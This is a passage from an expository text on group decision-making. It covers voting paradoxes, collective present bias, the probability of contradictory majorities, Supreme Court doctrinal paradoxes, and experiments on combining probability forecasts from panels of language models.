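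The winning combination can be contradictory as well as unpopular. If three votes compare three options in pairs, YYY (yes on all three) can mean that the group prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. In 1846 the House of Representatives considered money for a settlement with Mexico, with or without a ban on slavery in any land acquired. According to the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of members' preferences, the money with the ban would have beaten the money alone by 93 votes to 79, the money alone would have beaten doing nothing by a wide margin, and doing nothing would have beaten the money with the ban by 107 to 65. Brams and colleagues conclude that the order of voting determined the choice.

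Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) found that similar paradoxes arise even when voters deciding issue by issue are strategic, adjusting their votes on one issue to what they expect on the next. Changing the order of the issues can't completely prevent these paradoxes.

Voting on complete plans carries the opposite risk, known as Ostrogorski's paradox. Suppose five agents choose between plans X and Y, which differ on three points. Two agents favour X on every point. The other three each favour X on one point, a different one for each agent, and Y on the remaining two. If every agent votes for the plan it agrees with on more points, Y wins by three to two. Yet three of the five agents favour X on each point, so the group adopts a coherent plan but goes against the majority on every point.

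### Groups that reverse themselves as time passes

A group can also depart from its own plan just because time passes. An agent's *discount factor* is the number by which it multiplies a reward's value for each period of delay. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 10 due in two periods is worth 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 now. Such an agent never changes which of two rewards with fixed dates it prefers just because both come closer, since each passing period multiplies both values by the same number.

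Suppose two agents have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the group decides by averaging their valuations. It must choose between a reward of 10 at one date and 14 a period later.

| | 10 now | 14 in one period | 10 in five periods | 14 in six periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Agent with 0.9 | 10 | 12.6 | 5.90 | 7.44 |
| Average | 10 | 9.8 | 3.11 | 3.83 |

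Whether the 10 is five periods away or due now, the impatient agent prefers it and the patient agent prefers the 14. The group plans to wait for the 14 but takes the 10 when it is due. From five periods away, the impatient agent hardly cares which reward the group gets, so the group follows the patient agent's preference. When the 10 is due, the impatient agent would lose 3 by waiting and the patient agent would gain only 2.6.

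In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that this present bias affects every weighted average of the preferences of agents who value outcomes alike but discount them differently, as long as at least two agents with different discount factors have some weight. The further away the rewards are, the closer the group's patience comes to that of its most patient member. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward due in t periods gets the average weight ∫₀¹ xᵗ dx = 1/(1 + t). Psychologists and economists use this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe individuals who keep putting off their good intentions.

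Their main theorem covers more than averages. It makes these assumptions:

- All members experience the same stream of outcomes over several periods. Each values it by adding up the discounted values of the outcomes, and the members' discount factors differ.
- The group ranks streams by a single utility function, which is smooth in the mathematical sense.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
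- The group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both begin one period later, after an identical first outcome, or if an outcome they share changes in both. Jackson and Yariv call this time consistency.

The only rankings that meet all these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that they copy one member's.

Giving the group its own discount factor of 0.7 would make its choices between single rewards consistent, as Jackson and Yariv accept, but this fails for longer streams of rewards. With the single rewards, the group would value the 14 at 9.8 when the 10 is due, so it would prefer the 10, and it would have the same preference from any distance. For a longer stream, suppose the agents have a steady income of 100 per period and can receive 24 extra now if they give up 70 next period and receive 50 extra in the period after that. At a discount factor of 0.5 the deal is worth 24 − 35 +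 12.5 = 1.5, and at 0.9 it is worth 24 − 63 + 40.5 = 1.5. At 0.7 it is worth 24 − 49 + 24.5 = −0.5, so the group would turn down a deal that both members want. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv construct deals of this kind for any group discount factor that no member shares.

Majority voting can also give incoherent results. Jackson and Yariv consider three agents with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Plan 1 keeps income steady. Plan 2 adds 1 to that income now, subtracts 6 next period and adds 6 the period after. Plan 3 adds 2, subtracts 6 and adds 3 in the same periods. Majorities prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1, Plan 3 to Plan 2, and Plan 1 to Plan 3. If the group votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the remaining plan always wins, so the order of the votes again determines the outcome.

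### What commitment changes

Jackson and Yariv note that groups without a dictator can avoid reversals only if they have some way to commit themselves. If the two agents bind themselves five periods ahead to wait for the 14, they will get it. But commitment doesn't make the group's preferences more consistent, and the result now depends on when the group commits. If the agents had first discussed the matter when the 10 was due, they would have taken it.

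Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that a group can be time consistent without a dictator. A group is time consistent if the plan it prefers today is still the one it prefers tomorrow. Jackson and Yariv's condition also requires *time invariance*, meaning that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. Without time invariance, averaging is time consistent provided that, after t periods, a member with starting weight w and discount factor β has a weight proportional to wβᵗ. The two agents start with equal weights, but after five periods the impatient one has about 5 per cent and the patient one 95 per cent. When the 10 is due, the group values the 14 at about 12.3, so it waits as planned.

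Under these weights, the group acts as though it were still following its original plan, but the impatient agent gradually loses its influence. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twin sisters who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent most of her share, while the patient twin has saved. A planner who ignored the past would split the remaining money equally, and would do so again after the impatient twin spent her new share. Millner and Heal believe most people would find that unfair to the saver. The argument is weaker for the two agents, because they share every reward and the impatient one has not used up anything of its own.

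The experimental evidence doesn't settle how people handle such choices. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had subjects choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Each token stood for one of three dates, and a member with a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, got 1 cent for a token for the first date, 0.9 cents for the second and 0.81 cents for the third. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that every choice was a single decision made in advance. To test for reversals, the experimenters would have had to carry out the first period of the chosen plan and then ask the subjects whether they still wanted the rest.

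Millner and Heal see a stronger case for constant weights when the members change. They imagine a country that discovers oil and must decide in each generation how much to extract. Each generation will probably weigh the views of the people then alive, so it may well overturn the plan it inherited. A team of AI agents could face the same problem if its developer replaced some of the agents partway through a task, since the new agents would not have helped make the plan.

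## How likely contradictory majorities are

The theorems prove that contradictory majorities are possible, but a company with three reviewers also needs to know how often to expect them. List (2002) built a model to calculate this probability in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*. In the reviewers' case, each reviewer can hold one of four coherent judgment sets: accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. The policy then settles r. List assumes that the probability of holding any given set is the same for every member and that members judge independently.

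### When every judgment set is equally likely

Suppose each of the four sets has a chance of one quarter. Three reviewers can then vote in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely ways. A contradiction needs at least two votes for p, at least two for q and at most one for r. At least one reviewer must accept both p and q, because otherwise the votes for p and q would require four reviewers. No more than one can, because anyone who accepts both also accepts r. Of the other two, one must accept only p and the other only q. The three reviewers can hold these sets in six ways, so the chance is 6/64, or about 9.4 per cent.

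In a very large group, the chance of contradictory majorities is close to 25 per cent. Each premise passes half the time, so both pass a quarter of the time, and r almost never gets a majority because only about a quarter of the members accept it. The chance is lower in a small group because r sometimes passes by luck. With three reviewers, p and q both pass in 16 of the 64 cases, but r also passes in ten of those, which leaves six contradictory cases, or 9.4 per cent. The chance rises to 21.6 per cent with 11 members and 24.9 per cent with 31.

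The 25 per cent limit depends on the four chances being exactly equal, so it is a convenient starting point but a poor forecast for any real panel. Suppose the chance of accepting both premises is 26 per cent, the chance of accepting neither is 24 per cent, and the other two chances stay at 25 per cent. The chance of a contradiction then approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, although it is still only 54 per cent with 1,001 members. If the chances are 27 per cent for accepting only p, 25 per cent for only q and 24 per cent for each of the other two sets, each member has a 49 per cent chance of accepting q, and the chance of a contradiction falls towards zero as the group grows.

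### When members are usually right

Now suppose the software change really is authorised and reversible. Each reviewer judges each condition correctly with probability c, and getting one right doesn't affect the probability of getting the other right. A reviewer then accepts both conditions with probability c².

In a large group, the share of members who accept a proposition will be close to each member's chance of accepting it. If c is 0.6, about 60 per cent accept p and 60 per cent accept q, but only 36 per cent accept both, so the premises pass and r fails. If c is 0.8, about 64 per cent accept both, so all three propositions pass. The outcome changes at c ≈ 0.707, where c² equals one half. As the group grows, the chance of a contradiction approaches 1 if c is between 0.5 and 0.707, and approaches 0 if c is higher.

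For any odd number of members, the chance of contradictory majorities is M(c)² − M(c²), where M(x) is the chance that a majority says yes if each member says yes with chance x. The first term is the chance that both premises pass, and the second is the chance that r passes too. For three members, the formula simplifies to 6c⁴(1 − c)².

| Chance of judging each condition correctly | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
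|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 38% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

The turning point hardly matters for a panel of three. Its chance of a contradiction peaks at about 13 per cent, when c is two thirds, and is still 10 per cent when c is 0.8.

If at least one condition is false, a large group whose members are right more often than not will reject it, so the chance of a contradiction approaches zero as the group grows. Small panels also contradict themselves less often when a condition is false. Three reviewers with c = 0.8 contradict themselves as a group on about 10 per cent of the changes that meet both conditions, 2.5 per cent of those that meet one, and 0.6 per cent of those that meet neither. A release program that reads only the vote on r would therefore block some good changes even though majorities find that they meet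 both conditions. The pattern is reversed for policies with "or". If the policy is to halt a release that has a security fault or a data fault, most contradictions arise when the release has neither. In those cases, one majority finds no security fault and another finds no data fault, yet a majority votes to halt.

Adding conditions makes contradictions much more likely. When all k conditions are true, the turning point is the k-th root of one half, which is about 0.79 for three conditions and 0.93 for ten. Three reviewers who are each right about each condition 90 per cent of the time have a 4 per cent chance of a contradiction with two conditions and a 47 per cent chance with ten.

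List concludes that the problem may be quite likely in practice, because decisions on which people are moderately competent seem common. This judgment about the world can't be confirmed from the model, and it depends heavily on the independence assumptions.

### When judgments are correlated

One of these assumptions concerns how a single member's judgments on different questions are related. A reviewer may get both conditions right by reading the change carefully, or both wrong by reading it carelessly. List points out that if every member is right about p exactly when they are right about q, no contradictions arise. For example, when both conditions are true, each reviewer accepts both or neither, so p, q and r get the same number of votes.

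Correlation that makes members more alike has a similar effect. List mentions this without modelling it, but a simple extension gives an idea of the effect's size. Suppose each of the three reviewers copies one shared set of answers with probability s and otherwise judges alone, and the shared set comes from the same distribution as everyone's own judgments. If two or more reviewers copy, they form a coherent majority on every question. A contradiction is therefore possible only if at most one copies, which has probability (1 − s)²(1 + 2s). The original 9.4 per cent chance of a contradiction falls by half when s is 0.5 and to about 0.3 per cent when s is 0.9.

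Agents that are near-copies of one another rarely produce contradictory majorities, but they can all be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

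Contradictions become more frequent than the model predicts when members differ systematically. Suppose the change meets both conditions and Reviewer 1 always sees this. Reviewer 2 wrongly doubts reversibility half the time, and Reviewer 3 wrongly doubts authorisation half the time. They make no other mistakes. The group contradicts itself when both doubts occur together, which happens 25 per cent of the time if they are independent. Across both conditions, these reviewers are right five times out of six on average. Three identical, independent reviewers with that accuracy would contradict themselves only 8 per cent of the time. A company that picks reviewers for different specialities should therefore expect more contradictions than List's formula gives for their average accuracy.

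### Evidence from the US Supreme Court

Courts are the best-documented human groups for studying contradictory majorities because judges publish their reasons along with their votes. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, reports 146 doctrinal paradoxes among 7,417 Supreme Court precedents from 1946 to 2010, or about 2 per cent. He looked for cases where no opinion had majority support and where either several legal issues were at stake or the justices did not split along a single left-right line. Law students then read the opinions and recorded which justices accepted which reasons.

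A well-known example is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), on whether a company from the District of Columbia, which is not a state, could sue a Virginia business in federal court. Two justices thought the Constitution already allowed this. Three others disagreed but thought Congress could allow it. The company won five to four, although the Court rejected the first reason seven to two and the second six to three.

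If nine justices chose among the four judgment sets at random, List's model would give a contradiction in about 20 per cent of cases, ten times the rate that Hitt found. The comparison is rough because many cases depend on a single issue, and justices share training and often agree. Hitt may also have missed some paradoxes, since he counted only cases that passed his initial filter. He found paradoxes in about 11 per cent of the decisions that struck down an act of Congress, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others.

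Later courts found these precedents hard to use. Hitt's estimates, which adjust for the age, subject and importance of the cases, imply that the Supreme Court followed them about 24 per cent less often than other precedents, appeals courts 29 per cent less and district courts 46 per cent less. The Supreme Court nevertheless cited them more often, which Hitt attributes to justices criticising or clarifying them. In a later book, *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, he argues that the Court will sometimes contradict itself or give no majority reason if it puts resolving disputes first, but can put consistency first only by leaving disputes unresolved.

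*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines which parts of a contradictory decision later judges rely on. It uses cases in which a majority agreed on a ruling but no single reason for it had majority support. In *Tidewater*, for instance, five justices agreed that the company could sue but disagreed about why. If later judges treated the Court as a single agent with coherent views, they should give the reasons as much authority as the ruling that rests on them.

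The researchers found 16 such cases and analysed 14, because the citation database did not yet cover the two most recent. For each case they compared the balance of positive and negative references to the ruling with the balance for each reason. The ruling scored higher than the main opinion's reason in nine cases, lower in three and the same in two. It scored higher than the rival reason in 11 cases, lower in two and the same in one. Each comparison was statistically significant by the study's main test, but the typical differences were small, and the ruling scored higher than both reasons in only seven of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether rulings tend to score higher than both reasons was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

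The sample is small, and the researchers relied on AI models to find many of the cases and classify all the citations. Judges may also endorse a ruling more readily than its reasoning simply because the ruling commits them to less. Still, the study fits with legal scholars' reports that in every known dilemma, later readers took the Court to have decided on the outcome the majority voted for. The first release program treats the reviewers' votes in much the same way, using only the last column.

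### Panels of language models

No published study appears to measure how often panels of language models fall into a discursive dilemma. The closest is *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which four models turned written descriptions of procedures into flowcharts. Among other requirements, a valid flowchart needed a single starting point, a path from there to every other step, and at least two exits from each decision. For each description, the researchers took ten flowcharts from the same model and kept every arrow that appeared in a majority of them.

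Flowcharts that the models produced in one go obeyed all the rules 93 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the voted flowcharts did so only 51 to 71 per cent of the time. Voting removed some wrong arrows but also lost more of the right ones. The lost arrows probably explain much of the drop, because several rules require at least one arrow of a particular kind, and voting can reject every candidate, as it did with the three tools.

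The results differed on other tasks. When the models arranged concepts in a hierarchy, voting increased rule-breaking for three models and did not change it for the fourth. When they wrote small programs, voting produced more programs that ran but fewer that gave the right answer. The increase in programs that ran may be due to so many of the single programs having failed.

These figures don't measure how often discursive dilemmas occur, because the voters were ten samples from one model, some samples broke the rules themselves, and the single flowcharts came from separate runs with less randomness. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in two sizes each, are also old now.

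Counting contradictory majorities directly would require a panel of different models and a large set of cases with a written policy and known answers, such as real software changes that engineers have already checked. Each model would judge p, q and r together, without seeing the others' answers. Researchers would keep every vote, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) recommends for panels of AI advisers, and count the cases in which every member is coherent but the majorities are not. They could compare this count with the number expected from independent members of the same accuracy, and repeat the test with copies of one model and with reviewers assigned to different specialities. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a thousand cases would yield about ten contradictions, so a small pilot could easily find none.

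The researchers would also have to separate the group's contradictions from its members' own inconsistency. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three AI judges each changed their verdict on 12 to 24 per cent of pairs when they scored criteria one at a time instead of all together. Repeating the same request changed 7 to 14 per cent. Asking for p, q and r in separate prompts rather than together could therefore produce contradictions that voting didn't cause, so each model should answer several times in each format.

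Existing records might provide a first estimate with less work. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three AI judges vote on individual assertions, and a researcher could look for sets of logically linked assertions. The published totals are some evidence that contradictions would be rare between at least two of the judges. Claude passed 63.5 per cent of the assertions and GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 per cent, and they disagreed on 11.1 per cent. If Claude had passed every assertion that GPT-5.4 passed, they would have disagreed on 9.9 per cent, so in almost all their disagreements Claude passed the assertion and GPT-5.4 failed it. Judges who differ only in strictness can't produce contradictory majorities, but the third judge, Gemini, agreed less closely with the others and might differ from them in more than strictness.

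## Combining probabilities from several agents

The company could ask its three reviewers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes, and average their answers to each question. This is a *linear pool*, a weighted average in which each member's weight stays the same from question to question. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) traces the method back at least to Stone in 1961. Like majority voting, a linear pool handles each question separately, but the pooled probabilities are coherent if every member's are.

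### Why averages stay coherent

Suppose the reviewers give these probabilities and the company weights them equally:

| | Authorised (p) | Reversible (q) | Deploy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The company's policy allows four situations: both conditions hold, only p holds, only q holds, or neither holds. A reviewer's probabilities are coherent if they follow from giving these situations non-negative chances that add up to 1. Reviewer 1's chances, in that order, are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, Reviewer 2's are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and Reviewer 3's are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. Averaging them gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which are also non-negative and add up to 1. Each probability in the table is a sum of chances, and the result is the same whether we sum or average first.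 The averaged chances therefore produce the bottom row of the table, so that row is coherent.

The argument works for any number of agents, any weights and any constraints, and the averaging program doesn't need to be given the constraints. Averaging preserves coherence because the set of coherent probabilities is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Averaging failed in Dietrich and List's GDP example because the set of consistent forecasts there isn't convex.

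Linear pools also satisfy independence, the condition that ruled out everything except dictatorship on many yes-or-no agendas. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) shows conversely that on all "non-nested" agendas, roughly those whose propositions don't form a single chain in which each entails the next, a rule must be a linear pool if it satisfies independence and preserves any consensus among the members, even one they haven't revealed. A dictatorship is the extreme case of a linear pool, in which one member has all the weight.

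None of this helps if the members are themselves incoherent. Kotawala's statistical test detected incoherence in three of four language models, each working alone. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) describes a hypothetical influenza expert, Amira, who gives a probability of 0.5 that the next pandemic will come in a certain year and 0.1 that it won't. One repair is to use the nearest coherent numbers by squared distance, which adds the same amount to both and gives 0.7 and 0.3. Another is to multiply both by the same factor, which gives 0.83 and 0.17.

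A second expert, Benito, gives 0.2 and 0.6, which the first repair turns into 0.3 and 0.7. If Amira has a weight of 0.4 and Benito 0.6, averaging the repaired numbers gives 0.46 for a pandemic. Averaging the original numbers gives 0.32 and 0.40, and repairing those also gives 0.46. Pettigrew proves that the order of averaging and repairing never matters with this repair, but it can matter if the company repairs by multiplying instead.

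### Thresholds bring the dilemma back

The release program eventually has to ship the change or block it. If it treats any probability above 0.5 as a yes, the pooled values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 become yes, yes and no, which is the original contradiction. The probabilities are consistent, because each condition can be likely to hold even when both are unlikely to hold together. The contradiction arises when the program treats 0.6 as certain.

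A single agent with these probabilities would have the same problem, which philosophers call the lottery paradox. Someone who believes every proposition with a probability of at least 0.999999 will believe of each ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, show that this paradox and the discursive dilemma have a common source. They note that if each member is coherent, the shares of members who accept each proposition obey the laws of probability. In the original table of votes, for instance, the shares were two thirds, two thirds and one third. Majority voting is therefore a linear pool of ones and zeros followed by a threshold of one half.

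They then prove an impossibility theorem for turning one set of coherent probabilities into beliefs. On richly connected agendas, no rule can simultaneously work for all coherent probabilities, always give complete and consistent beliefs, decide on each proposition from its own probability alone, and leave certainties as they are. If the beliefs needn't be complete but must include everything that follows from them, the only rule left is to believe exactly those propositions whose probability is 1.

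Raising the threshold can prevent contradictions, but it doesn't ensure completeness. For the three reviewers, any threshold above two thirds is enough to avoid contradictions, by the same arithmetic as for supermajorities. But if the threshold is just above two thirds and the pooled values are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the company would accept both conditions and leave open whether to deploy, even though accepting both conditions settles that question under the policy.

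*Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim, 2023) shows that the company would not do better by working directly from the reviewers' separate probabilities instead of their average, even with a different test for each question. The result applies to agendas that meet the conditions of the yes-or-no dictatorship theorem, as the reviewers' agenda does once it includes the question about the test server. For a group of three or more, any rule that decides question by question, respects unanimous certainty and accepts whatever follows from its verdicts is an oligarchy. The group accepts a proposition only if every member of some fixed subgroup gives it a probability of exactly 1. If the rule also treats members equally, the subgroup is the whole group. Since careful agents rarely give a probability of 1 to anything, such a group would hardly ever accept anything.

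A release program can avoid the dilemma by applying a threshold only to the pooled probability of r and keeping the other two answers as probabilities. The record would then read 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which explains the refusal to deploy in a way that the yes-or-no record could not. The dilemma returns if another program later rounds one of the other two probabilities to a yes or no, for instance by skipping a backup because it treats the change as reversible.

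### Averaging loses shared independence

Suppose two agents both think authorisation and reversibility are unrelated, so learning about one should not change the company's probability for the other. Agent A gives each a probability of 0.2, and Agent B gives each 0.8.

| | p | q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

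If p and q were also independent in the pool, the last figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The pooled numbers are coherent, but they imply a connection between p and q that both agents deny. For two equally weighted agents, the gap between the pooled figure and this product is a quarter of the difference between their probabilities for p times the difference for q, here 0.6 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.09. The gap disappears if they agree on either question. As in the GDP example, the cause is that independence requires one number to be the product of two others.

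*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines several versions of the requirement that a pool keep any independence its members agree on. The strongest covers all events, including combinations such as "either the first and not the second, or the third". A weaker one covers only the basic events. The two agents' linear pool fails even the weaker version, because learning p raises the pooled probability of q from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

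Whether this is a fault depends on what the average is for. If the company thinks that one of the two agents is right but doesn't know which, the connection makes sense. Finding that the change is authorised is evidence for Agent B, who thought this more likely, and should raise B's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of q then becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, as in the pool. (Developers who mix language models have to shift the weights in a similar way as a text unfolds.) But if the agents have a good reason to believe the conditions are unrelated, such as different departments handling them, averaging loses knowledge that both agents had. Two programs could also reach different decisions from the same pool. For example, if the company ships at anything above 0.3, a program that multiplies the pooled 0.5s to get 0.25 would not ship, but one that uses the pooled probability of both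 conditions, 0.34, would.

A *product pool* keeps the independence in this example. For each of the four situations, it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales the four products to add up to 1, which gives each situation a probability of 0.25. The drawback is that the group's answer to one question depends on the members' answers to others. Suppose two agents both give p a probability of 0.5, but one is certain that q is true if p is, and the other is certain that q is false if p is true. Each agent gives zero probability to one of the two situations in which p is true, so the product pool gives zero to both, and therefore to p.

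### One owner for each question

A linear pool requires every agent to answer every question, which multiplies the computation by the number of agents. Developers often use *owner selection* instead, in which the program sends each question to one agent and combines the answers without changing them.

Owner selection is formally an average whose weights change from question to question, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the company asks Reviewer 2 about authorisation, Reviewer 3 about reversibility, and Reviewer 2 again about deployment. From the first table, it gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. These are incoherent because, given the first two probabilities, the third must be at least 0.6. A company that gave more weight to whichever reviewer knew most about each question could have a milder form of the same problem.

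Kotawala measures how far such an answer is from being coherent. The reviewers' three probabilities are a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The four possible situations are corners of the cube: (1, 1, 1) if both conditions hold, (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) if only one does, and (0, 0, 0) if neither does. The coherent answers are all the weighted averages of those four corners. They form a flat-sided solid called the *coherent polytope*, which here fills a sixth of the cube. The *residual* is the straight-line distance from the combined answer to the nearest point in the polytope, after each agent's own answers have become coherent.

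In the earlier example, the probabilities are p = 0.9 for authorised, q = 0.9 for reversible and r = 0.5 for deploy. They are coherent only if p + q − r is at most 1, but here it is 1.3. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17.

Kotawala proves that under owner selection, coherent agents are certain to give a coherent combined answer if and only if the joint polytope is the product of the local ones, meaning that any coherent answer from one agent fits with any coherent answer from every other. If the joint polytope is the product, every combination of coherent answers is coherent by definition. If it is smaller, some combination is incoherent even though each agent's part is coherent, and owner selection will produce that combination when each agent gives its part. In the reviewers' case, each agent may give any number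 from 0 to 1, so the product is the whole cube, but the joint polytope is much smaller.

The guarantee holds only when no constraint links questions that belong to different agents. Assigning all three of the reviewers' questions to one agent would meet this condition. The theorem shows that questions linked across agents can produce incoherent results, but not how often they will.

The residual also limits the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book. At prices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, a system would buy a bet on p and a bet on q and sell a bet on r, each paying 1, for a net cost of 1.30. If both conditions hold, it collects 2 and pays out 1. If only one holds, it collects 1, and if neither does, it collects nothing. So it always loses at least 0.30. Kotawala shows that, for the kinds of constraint in the experiments, the guaranteed loss from betting one unit at a time is at most √m times the residual,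 where m is the number of questions. Here the guaranteed loss equals that limit, since √3 × 0.173 = 0.30.

The size of the residual depends on how much the agents disagree. Suppose one agent gives a Republican win 0.6 and a Democratic win 0.4, and another gives the reverse. If the program assigns the two questions at random, half the possible assignments use the same agent for both and are coherent. In the other half, the probabilities add up to 1.2 or 0.8, and the squared residual is 0.02. The expected squared residual is 0.01, which is also the variance of the two agents' answers to each question. Kotawala proves that, for any set of exclusive outcomes, the expected squared residual equals this variance averaged over the outcomes, as long as the repair doesn't push a probability below zero.

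### How often owner selection goes wrong

Kotawala's main experiment used 469 sets of linked questions about future events. Most came from a benchmark that Paleka and colleagues built to test whether forecasters are consistent, and 67 came from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged each model's answers and made them coherent across the whole set. A program then picked one model at random for each question, repeating this four times per set to give 1,876 cases. Since each model was coherent on the whole set, any residual had to come from mixing them.

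| Linked questions | Cases with a positive residual | Mean residual, four models | Mean residual, four runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Two events, and both together | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Two events, and at least one of them | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |

The percentages cover all 1,876 cases, while the means come from a smaller comparison. The 66 per cent understates the problem because, when there are only two questions, the program gives both to the same model a quarter of the time, and those cases can't go wrong. The formula based on disagreement predicted the average squared residual to within 7 per cent for three of the four kinds of question, and was about a fifth too high for the fourth ("both together").

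In the last column, Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku. Between 22 and 60 per cent of the residual remained, so using a single model only reduces the problem. When Kotawala turned off the randomness in the model's word choices, the residual rose for three kinds of question and fell for exclusive outcomes. Kotawala takes this as evidence that sampling noise isn't the cause. But the result is hard to interpret, because runs that are each coherent can be incoherent together only if they differ, and without that randomness they should hardly differ. Raising the number of samples from 8 to 32 left the residual of a three-model panel almost unchanged, which is better evidence against noise.

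Random assignment is also unrealistic, so Kotawala had Claude Haiku act as a planner on 20 sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Haiku chose a specialist for each outcome and wrote that specialist's instructions. The mean residual fell from 0.231 under random assignment to 0.113, but all 20 combined forecasts were still incoherent.

A panel of stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) gave a similar result on the Polymarket sets. The residual was positive in 97.8 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for the original panel, but its mean fell from 0.118 to 0.072. For a set of four outcomes, this means the gap between the probabilities' total and 1 shrank from about 0.24 to about 0.14.

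These percentages count any positive residual, however small, so they overstate the problem. With the stronger panel, only 43 per cent of the residuals were above 0.05, which for four outcomes means that the probabilities added up to more than 1.1 or less than 0.9. In the main experiment, half the forecasts that Kotawala later checked against real outcomes had residuals of 0.004 or less, and correcting them made no measurable difference.

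The rates also depend on how a system assigns questions to models. When the assignment was fixed instead of random, the share of positive residuals rose to 98.5 per cent for an event and its opposite. It fell to 36 per cent for exclusive outcomes, mainly because one model then owned all the outcomes in a set. The experiments are strong evidence that owner selection often breaks probability constraints when different models own linked questions, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems, because none of them tested a system that people were using for real work.

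### Repairing the combined answer

Kotawala tried to reduce the residual by giving the specialists more information, testing a panel of five models on 100 sets of exclusive outcomes. When each specialist saw only its own outcome, the mean residual was 0.235. Listing the other outcomes reduced it to 0.090. Also telling the specialists that the probabilities must sum to 1 brought it to 0.081, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. Seeing the other outcomes evidently helped more than being told the rule, perhaps because a specialist can't follow the rule without knowing what the others will answer.

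Some incoherence remains even when the specialists see one another's answers. On the planner's 20 sets, Kotawala gave them the full list of outcomes, the sum rule and one another's earlier estimates. The mean residual fell from 0.519, when each saw only its own question, to 0.298. The residual fell on 16 sets and rose on three, and no combined forecast became fully coherent. If all the specialists see that their total is too high, each still has to guess how much the others will lower their estimates.

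Letting each specialist search the web about its own outcome made the mean residual on 30 sets slightly worse, raising it from 0.260 to 0.283. The worst case was a forecast of world population in mid-2027, divided into three ranges. Each specialist found recent United Nations estimates, took them as support for its own range and gave that range a probability of about 0.7, so the sum of the three probabilities rose from 1.25 to 2.22.

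Asking another language model to reconcile the answers worked much better. It cut the mean residual from 0.214 to 0.028, though 15 of 100 sets stayed above 0.05 and seven got worse. Kotawala calls this a failed remedy, which seems harsh for a reduction of almost 90%. Planners that could question the specialists repeatedly before answering did better still. Claude Haiku got the mean below 0.01 with nearly five times as many calls to the specialists, and GPT-5.5 eliminated the residual with about seven times as many.

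To repair incoherence, Kotawala prefers to compute the nearest coherent answer directly. This *projection* takes about a millisecond per set and needs no further model calls. For exclusive outcomes, it usually subtracts an equal share of the excess from each probability. For more complicated constraints, it corrects violations in turn until none remain.

If the true probabilities are coherent, projection is guaranteed to bring an incoherent answer closer to them, reducing the squared distance by at least the square of the residual. When compared with actual outcomes, projection reduced the squared error by between 0.005 and 0.014 for three of the four kinds of question. For "at least one of them" questions, the error rose by 0.003, which could be chance. Kotawala suspects that some recorded outcomes in those sets didn't follow the logic the questions assumed, in which case the guarantee doesn't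 apply.

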